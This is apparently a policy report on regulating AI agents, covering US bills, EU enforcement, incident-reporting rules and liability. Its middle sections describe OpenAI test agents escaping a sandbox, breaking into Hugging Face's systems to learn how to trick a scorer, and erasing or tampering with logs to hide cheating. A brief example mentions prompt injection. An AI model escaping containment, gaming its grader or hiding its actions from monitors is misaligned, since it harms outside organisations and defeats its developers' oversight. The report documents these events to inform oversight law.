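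The FTC could deregister a provider and seek penalties for each user affected, which would add up to a very large sum if an agent mishandled a million customers' data. Platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers and set privacy and security standards for the rest. Some platforms offer competing agents and might use security as an excuse to keep rivals out. The draft would therefore require platforms to report each refusal to the FTC, give the provider time to fix the problem and allow an appeal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still questions how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways in.

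### Guidance for companies that use agents

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy. A company can restrict one without restricting the other. For example, it can let an agent plan its own research but give it read-only access to the customer database.

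The framework also recommends managing agents' identities so that a company can trace what each one did. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, companies that use outside agents should check whether the product offers access keys limited to particular functions, a separate identity token for each agent, and detailed logs of tool use. If it doesn't, they should consider alternatives. A buyer could put this list into a contract, which is probably the fastest way to make any of it binding.

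The guidance published on 1 May by the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British cybersecurity centres and two American agencies is more cautious. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026) advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already go well beyond that. An agent that issues refunds or ranks job applicants is hard to describe as low-risk, so a company that follows the advice strictly would have to give up some of the most common uses.

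Neither document creates a legal duty, and both use "should" where a statute would use "must".

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House, September 2026 | Nobody yet; federal agencies and contractors if it passes |
| AI AGENT Act | Introduced in the Senate, July 2026 | Nobody yet; large platforms and providers of consumer agents if it passes |
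| Singapore's framework | Guidance, January 2026, revised in May | Nobody |
| Six agencies' guidance | Guidance, May 2026 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, duty to keep logs | Law, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Companies that provide or use high-risk systems |

The guidance may still matter in court. If a company gives all its agents the same permanent password and a thief uses it, a judge could ask why the company ignored advice that six national agencies had published.

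### Unregistered agents and criminals

The AI AGENT Act's register covers agents that connect to a platform through an interface meant for agents. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's own browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. Such agents are already in use, and IMDA describes them as able to do anything a person can do with a computer and a browser. If Ana's agent logs in with her password and clicks "buy", the purchase looks to the marketplace as if Ana made it herself.

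A provider that wanted to avoid the FTC could therefore build a browser agent. Supporters fairly reply that a registered agent gets guaranteed access on fair terms, while a platform can block a disguised one whenever it detects it. This should persuade large, honest providers to register. It will do less to persuade small ones, and the draft makes things harder for them by treating a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, who must register before using the interface. It would be better to exempt such people from registration and require every agent that makes purchases to identify itself as an agent, however it reaches the platform.

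Criminals won't register their agents, and they can steal the identity of a registered one. The six agencies warn that such theft is easy when companies keep secret keys unchanged for long periods or share them among several agents. Security software that looks for unusual behaviour may miss the thief, because the activity appears to come from a trusted agent.

Car number plates have the same weakness. Thieves use false ones, but plates still help the police identify the many drivers who use real ones. An identifier is most useful when an honest company's agent goes wrong and the victim needs to find the company quickly. Narrow permissions protect better against criminals, because they limit the damage from a stolen identity even if nobody notices the theft.

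### Agents that hire other agents

Ana's agent might ask a second agent to compare prices and a third to arrange delivery. Some systems also create temporary agents for parts of a task. In a safe chain of delegation, no agent can pass on authority that is broader or lasts longer than its own. If Ana's permission covers buying shoes until midnight, the delivery agent can't use it to buy a television, or to buy anything after midnight.

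Permissions to spend money need an extra check because they add up. Suppose Ana's agent gives each of three helpers permission to spend up to $120. Each permission is within Ana's $120 limit, but together they allow $360. To prevent this, the agent has to divide the $120 among its helpers, or the bank has to count all their spending against the same limit.

Under Warner's draft, an agent could pass on its authority only if the user had given specific permission, which she could withdraw, and the new agent would owe her the same duties. This would stop a provider from escaping its duties by subcontracting, but the clause seems to apply only when another company operates the new agent. A provider could create 50 helpers of its own without asking Ana, and the draft doesn't require a separate identifier for each. METR reported that about 700 agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. A log that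 recorded all their actions under one name would be of little use to an investigator.

If Ana has to give specific permission for every helper, she will soon approve them without reading the requests, as most people do with an agent's permission prompts. One clear choice at the start would serve her better, such as allowing helpers from registered providers within the same total budget.

### The privacy cost of complete logs

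A full record of what a shopping agent did for Ana would list the medicines and gifts she bought, and everything she considered but didn't buy. A log of an office agent also records the activity of the employee who instructs it, and an employer could use real-time monitoring of agents to watch staff. Chan, Ezell and colleagues were concerned that all three of their measures could reduce privacy and give power to whoever collects the records.

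Warner's draft limits this in sensible ways. The FTC's register would list providers but not purchases. The provider would keep records of what the agent did, and couldn't sell Ana's data or use it for advertising or profiling. Ana could also tell the agent to delete records.

This last right protects her from snooping, but it weakens the log as evidence. If Ana deletes the record of a purchase and then claims she never authorised it, the provider has lost its best defence. The provider might also make deletion the default and then have no records to show a regulator. The draft doesn't specify how long a provider must keep records that nobody has asked it to delete.

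The fingerprints in a linked log make it possible to delete the details of an action and keep the log intact. The provider can store the details of each action separately, add a long random number to each one and put only the fingerprint of the combination in the log. Without the random number, someone could guess "running shoes, size 39, $115" and check whether the fingerprint matched. If Ana deletes the details and the random number, the record of what she bought is gone, but the log still shows that the agent took an action at that point and that nobody has altered the sequence. NIST could include this method in its standards under either bill. Congress would still have to decide how long providers must keep the details of payments, because a bank can't work out from a fingerprint how much money to refund.

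## Reporting and investigating incidents

The logs of an agent's actions usually belong to the company that runs it, and a company whose agent has harmed an outsider has reasons to keep them private. Incident reporting laws are meant to get some of that information to a public authority. Such a law must specify which events the company has to report, how soon and to whom, what evidence it must keep, and what the recipient can do next.

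California's SB 53 is the clearest working example of an incident-reporting law for AI. Its section on incidents, reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The public can't request the reports, but from January 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary every year.

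The section is weakest on evidence. A report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The section neither requires the developer to preserve logs nor allows the office to demand them.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

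### Triggers and deadlines

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority |
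| RAISE, New York (from January 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Article 73, EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
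| EU Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15, 10 and 2 days as above; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage; loss of control; resisting shutdown; hiding from monitoring | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |
| OpenAI's proposal | A model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information | "Prompt" | The affected organisation |

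Illinois uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California and New York. The two European rules are separate. Draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission (2025) covers only high-risk systems and leaves the most capable general-purpose models to Article 55, which requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines in days for these reports.

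### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability and confined the agents to a test environment without internet access. The agents got out and, without being told to, entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

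The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
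| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
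| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside investigators counted 70,000 messages on the message board from 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

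OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The managers who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board that another team had noticed in May. So the company had much of the relevant information six weeks before the break-in, but not in one place.

### Did anyone have to report it?

In California, whether the incident had to be reported depends on the last trigger in SB 53's definition, because nobody was hurt. That trigger requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in the days after the disclosure, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and thought it unclear whether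 the agents had deceived anyone or had just used every available means to solve the task. They found increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the financial harm was limited and almost any gain in ability raises the risk somewhat.

California's AI law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception. As Arnold and Llerena note, OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, so the evaluation is less of an obstacle than some reports suggested. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

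On 10 August a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That principle is reasonable, but in this case the company's own models carried out the intrusion.

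The hearing also took place 16 days before OpenAI published its full account. According to the technical report, models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating, and their written reasoning was explicit about it. This largely resolves the doubt about deception. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it showed no material increase in risk. By the end of August an official could reasonably have found all the conditions met, but a deadline of 15 days from 20 July would have passed on 4 August.

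The underlying flaw, which Arnold and Llerena identify, is that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive and dangerous before it knows whether to report, although reports are supposed to help answer those questions. California's legislators knowingly accepted some of this risk. A State Assembly analysis records amendments that limited certain categories to incidents that result in harm. If loss of control had been reportable without an injury, the office would have had a much easier case.

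New York's RAISE Act wasn't yet in force. If it had been, the deadline would have been 23 July, and there would have been the same doubts about the definition. The Act also wouldn't have covered an unreleased model developed and run entirely outside the state.

Article 73 didn't apply in the EU, because a hacking test inside a company isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses. The Code seems more likely to apply, since OpenAI has signed it and a break-in at another company is a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. If the five-day deadline ran from 20 July, a report to the AI Office would have been due on 25 July. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties under Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. However, agents running on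 another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had a duty to report at least that part.

California's law covers unreleased models but, with one narrow exception, requires a report only after someone is hurt. The Code requires a report of a break-in even if nobody is hurt, but The Next Web reads it as applying only to models on the market. A law that covered both unreleased models and break-ins that hurt nobody would have required a report.

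The public learned what happened because both companies chose to disclose it. Hugging Face also told law enforcement, according to The National (2026), and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with the authorities too.

The report in The Next Web's headline concerns another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there. Outside researchers discovered it. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report, but wouldn't say when. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident doesn't help if the company doesn't notice the incident. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the public report incidents, although the office may ignore their reports.

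### Finding the cause

A report that an agent did something harmful is of limited use unless someone can find out why. Suppose the online shop's complaints agent refunds €9,000 instead of €90. The model came from one company, the agent from a second and the refund tool from a third, and the shop chose the settings.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the amount | The text it received and its written reasoning | Model developer or system provider |
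| The agent sent 9,000 cents to a tool that counts in euros | The tool's documentation and the record of the call | System provider and toolmaker |
| The customer hid an instruction in the complaint | The original message | The shop |
| Nobody had set an upper limit | The settings on that day | The shop |

More than one of these can be true. A customer's hidden instruction may have caused the wrong refund, and a €200 limit would still have stopped it. Each company can truthfully say that its part worked as designed, and none can see the others' records. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and argue that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups causes by whether they lie in the system itself, in its context, such as prompt injection, or in how the agent understood its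 task. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools.

The Hugging Face case should have been easier, because OpenAI had trained the models, built the test and chosen the settings. But OpenAI and Hugging Face each needed the other's evidence to link the breach to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

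OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. An incident report that named only the model, and not its settings, would therefore leave out a large part of the cause. The difficulty of the test also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

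Even with the logs, investigators had to work out what the agents were after. OpenAI first said the agents wanted the solutions to the test. Forlini reports that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting answers they hadn't earned. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed that motive.

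OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, more access than any of these laws guarantees after an incident. But OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, and Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI's report also omits the instructions it gave the agents, which were among the first things Arnold and Llerena wanted to know. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, relays a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over claims that they had shared confidential information with independent evaluators. One said they had been the company's contact for the two outside groups. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information.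 Either way, an investigator who depends on the company's permission can't easily ask what managers knew and when.

Evidence can also disappear while engineers repair the damage. When OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in early July, it cleared the agents' message board, although it had kept a copy of the storage. On 3 August, two weeks after the public disclosure, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A statute could require companies to preserve their records from the first serious alert.

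The law shouldn't require companies to keep everything. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* puts the data OpenAI was reviewing at roughly 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. A workable list of required records would cover the agent's path, instructions, permissions and active safeguards. If several companies were involved, each would have to keep its own part of the record and give it to the same investigator.

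### Notice to the people affected

A victim who learns of a break-in can change its passwords the same day, while a regulator may take weeks to respond to a report. Under Lehane's proposal, Hugging Face would have been owed prompt written notice, because the agents circumvented its security and took confidential information. Lehane's trigger is also easier to apply than SB 53's, because the developer doesn't have to decide whether its model was deceptive or what the incident implies about future catastrophes.

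A requirement to report "promptly" needs a time limit and a starting point. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so it would have met any sensible deadline that ran from attribution. But by then the intrusion had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already discovered it. A deadline that ran from the first evidence of unauthorised access to an outside system would give victims more useful warning, even if the developer couldn't yet explain what had happened.

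OpenAI has since notified more people than its own proposal would require. Duball reports that by 30 September it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. It included cases where models might have made an online service unavailable or had otherwise harmed a website, even if they had stolen nothing. A legislator could adopt these broader criteria, since OpenAI has shown that a developer can apply them. The law should also cover individuals, because the agents used log-in credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, and a right reserved for organisations would exclude those users.

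Notifying victims can't replace reporting to a regulator. Each of the 100 organisations sees only its own incident, so only someone who receives all the notices can see that the incidents have a common cause.

### Would broad triggers flood the regulator?

The usual objection to a broader trigger is that officials would receive more reports than they can read, and would miss the serious ones. The numbers make this a real concern. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour at the leading developers. Suppose 30,000 reports a year reached one office and an official spent half an hour on each:

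30,000 × 0.5 hours = 15,000 hours.

That would occupy nine or ten people, each working 1,600 hours a year. A state could afford this, but half an hour is enough to sort a report, not to investigate it. Reporting would also burden companies, because the engineers who can explain an incident are often the ones trying to contain it.

Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to reduce the burden of reporting. A developer could send a short notice first and a full report once the incident is over, or only if officials ask for one. It could group minor incidents into periodic, anonymised summaries. A regulator given limited power to change the rules could drop categories of incident it has come to understand and add new ones. Arnold and Llerena accept that narrow triggers make sense where the paperwork is heavy, but California's report is only a few lines long, so its trigger can be much wider.

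Companies may still be reluctant to report incidents if they think a report will count against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's reporting template addresses this by stating that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. It isn't yet clear whether regulators and courts will treat reports that way.

A sensible minimum would be to require developers to send a short notice within 72 hours when they know an agent has entered or altered an outside system without permission, even if they haven't released the model. Minor cases, such as an agent that ignores a website's request not to visit, could go into a quarterly summary. These reports would miss misconduct that stays inside the developer's network, like the warning signs of May and June, so the summary should also cover agents that escape their test environment or disable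 monitoring.

At present the developer decides which incidents to disclose. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports from the previous six months. Nobody outside the company can compare these cases with the ones it left out, though they may well be the six most instructive.

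## Enforcement by regulators and liability in court

A regulator can see the incidents a developer left out only if it has the power to demand them. The European Commission has had that power over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The attorneys general of California and New York can sue large developers that break those states' frontier AI laws. People and companies harmed by an agent can also sue, mostly under liability rules that long predate AI agents.

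### What European authorities may demand

According to the European Commission, the AI Office can request information from providers of general-purpose models, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which its staff discuss problems with the provider, and reserves its formal powers for cases where that isn't enough.

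High-risk systems generally fall to national market surveillance authorities, which already check the safety of ordinary products. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, these authorities can demand documentation and datasets, see source code under certain conditions, inspect business premises without notice, and take a product apart to see how it works. They can also order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and ask other companies to cut off access to the interface through which customers reach it. This last power suits agents well because most of them run on a server, so there is no physical product to seize from shops.

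Which regulator supervises an AI agent depends on who built the agent and its underlying model. If the same company developed both, the AI Office supervises both. If a vendor built its agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that the AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, while the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

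A vendor could therefore change its supervisor by changing its model supplier. An investigation into a hiring agent may also require two authorities to share information. Even where the AI Office is in charge, it can't force its way into a building. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Commission needs national authorities for physical coercion, although it can fine a company that refuses to cooperate.

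People and companies can alert the AI Office through a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts can also warn it about risks. But the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue. A job applicant unlawfully rejected by an AI hiring agent can complain to an authority, but to sue she has to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination.

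### What state attorneys general can do

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duties postponed) | National authorities, or the AI Office if one company made both model and system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | Same | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
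| SB 53, California | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE, New York (from January 2027) | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European caps are the higher of the two figures, except that small companies get the lower one for breaches involving AI systems.

The two American laws let the attorney general ask a court for a penalty, but neither gives anyone the power to test a model or order its withdrawal. To gather evidence, the attorney general has to use the office's general investigative powers, as California's Department of Justice did when it subpoenaed OpenAI.

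The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, and a $1 million penalty in California would be 0.005% of revenue.

The total penalty under SB 53 depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer switches off a promised monitor for a week, leaving 500 agents unsupervised, a court could find one violation, one per day or one per agent, for a maximum of $1 million, $7 million or $500 million. SB 53 links the amount to the severity of the violation but leaves the counting to the court. Legislators could fix this by setting a daily rate, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

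### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered safety and copyright. A provider can be fined solely for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

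In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked into other organisations. One request concerned the Hugging Face incident, and the other an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

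*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents at all. One difficulty is that OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The dispute matters less when the AI Office requests information than when it imposes a fine, because the office can question any provider it supervises but must establish a breach before it can punish one.

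It may soon have to make that case. On 5 December, the Chinese business outlet Yicai relayed an American report that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month (*两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026).

American politics makes a large fine harder to impose. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law. Campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. By that standard, the AI Office has made a reasonable start. It asked questions within weeks and went back to two companies whose first answers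 lacked detail.

### Whether regulators have enough people

The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, against a goal of 140. By July 2026 it had 145, but many of them do work unrelated to enforcement, such as promoting the use of AI. A Commission official told Soares that 34 people worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

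Outside experts have asked for far more staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. METR, which has no laws to enforce, has about 30 staff who work almost entirely on evaluating the risks of agents.

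Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for senior technical jobs:

| Employer | Base pay per year |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, and over $724,000 for some roles |

The pay gap is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, because EU officials pay a special EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. Still, the British institute is also a public body, and its lowest salary for these jobs is above the AI Office's highest. For policy staff, the AI Office pays at least as much as the institute. It may therefore find it easier to hire people who can read a safety report than people who can test whether its claims are true.

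Testing also takes computing power. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers, but the AI Act doesn't specify how the AI Office will get enough. Renting it from a commercial cloud company could create a security risk if the model being tested is dangerous.

National authorities are at an earlier stage. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, member states were still deciding on the structure and size of these authorities, and a German draft law provided for 100 posts at the national body. The authorities will compete with Brussels, and with each other, for the same few specialists in AI agents.

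Touzet proposes concentrating on the handful of companies with the most capable models. If the safety team divided its 38 people among five developers, each developer would get seven or eight, which is enough to follow a company closely. This would leave nobody to watch the other 25 or more providers that received a request in August, but it is the right choice for severe risks. It does not address the ordinary harm that agents cause, for which injured people mostly have to seek redress themselves.

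### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose the online shop's complaints agent reveals a customer's address in a reply to a stranger, and the customer has to move house. The customer could base a claim on negligence, product liability or the law of agency.

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them damage. Software isn't a legal person and can't be careless, so the claimant must show that a person's careless decision led to what the agent did. For example, the business using the agent may have given it more access than it needed, or the vendor may have skipped a test. If everyone took reasonable care and the agent still went wrong, the claim fails. American courts also often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, which are the most common kind an office agent causes.

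Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. In many American states, she must also show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, such as one that checks the recipient before sending each message. One bad reply in a million doesn't prove a defect, because no agent is perfect. American courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

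The law of agency deals with people who act for others. An employer must pay for the wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A business must also honour a deal made by someone who appeared to have its authority. If these rules applied to AI agents, a customer suing a shop over its AI agent would only have to prove that the agent acted wrongly while working for the shop.

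But agency law requires an agent to be a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A program can still often bind its user to a contract, as an agent could. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed what they did.

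Whether the law treats an AI agent as an employee or an instrument matters more when the agent causes harm. A shop is automatically liable for an employee's carelessness, but when an instrument fails, the customer usually has to prove that the shop used it carelessly. A company can therefore reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with software, unless courts or legislators extend the rule for employees to AI agents. They should, at least for agents that deal with the public, because a customer who writes to a shop can't tell whether a clerk or software is answering and has no say in which it is.

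In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for failing to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

### California's AB 316 and the EU's new directive

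California's civil code takes a similar approach. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else shares the blame.

AB 316 therefore removes a defense without creating a new claim, so the customer still has to prove negligence or a defect. When several companies are involved, each can still blame the others, though not the agent.

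The EU has changed more. Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. Nannini and colleagues count it among the laws that providers of agents must deal with alongside the AI Act. It settles several of the questions that trouble American courts:

- Software is a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud.
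- The maker of a defective component is liable as well as the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.
- A court assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to learn after sale, and a maker remains responsible for the updates it controls.
- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
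- The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The last two rules are very helpful to people who sue over harm from agents, because the logs usually belong to the defendant. They no longer have to explain exactly how a language model went wrong.

However, the directive allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. Under the directive, a family can claim if an agent deletes their photographs, but a company can't claim if it loses their accounts, nor can a job applicant it wrongly rejects. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

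The Commission had proposed a second directive to make negligence by AI companies easier to prove, which could have covered some of these cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it

American courts have begun to decide who counts as having acted when an AI agent acts. The most important ruling so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, issued on 4 August 2026 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation.

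Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, then communicates with Amazon.

Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to label its assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a lower court banned the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. According to FindLaw's summary, the judge reasoned that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

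The appeals court lifted the ban because it thought Amazon unlikely to win. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could turn ordinary users of AI browsers into criminals, and courts prefer the milder reading of an unclear criminal statute. They reached the same result under a broader California law, which also covers anyone who causes access.

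The ruling is narrow because the judges were deciding on a temporary ban, before any trial, and on the facts of one product. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. *The Federal Agent Regulation Gap* (Nair, 2026) makes the ruling sound wider than it is by presenting it as an example of courts "defining the legal status of agents". On 10 September the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

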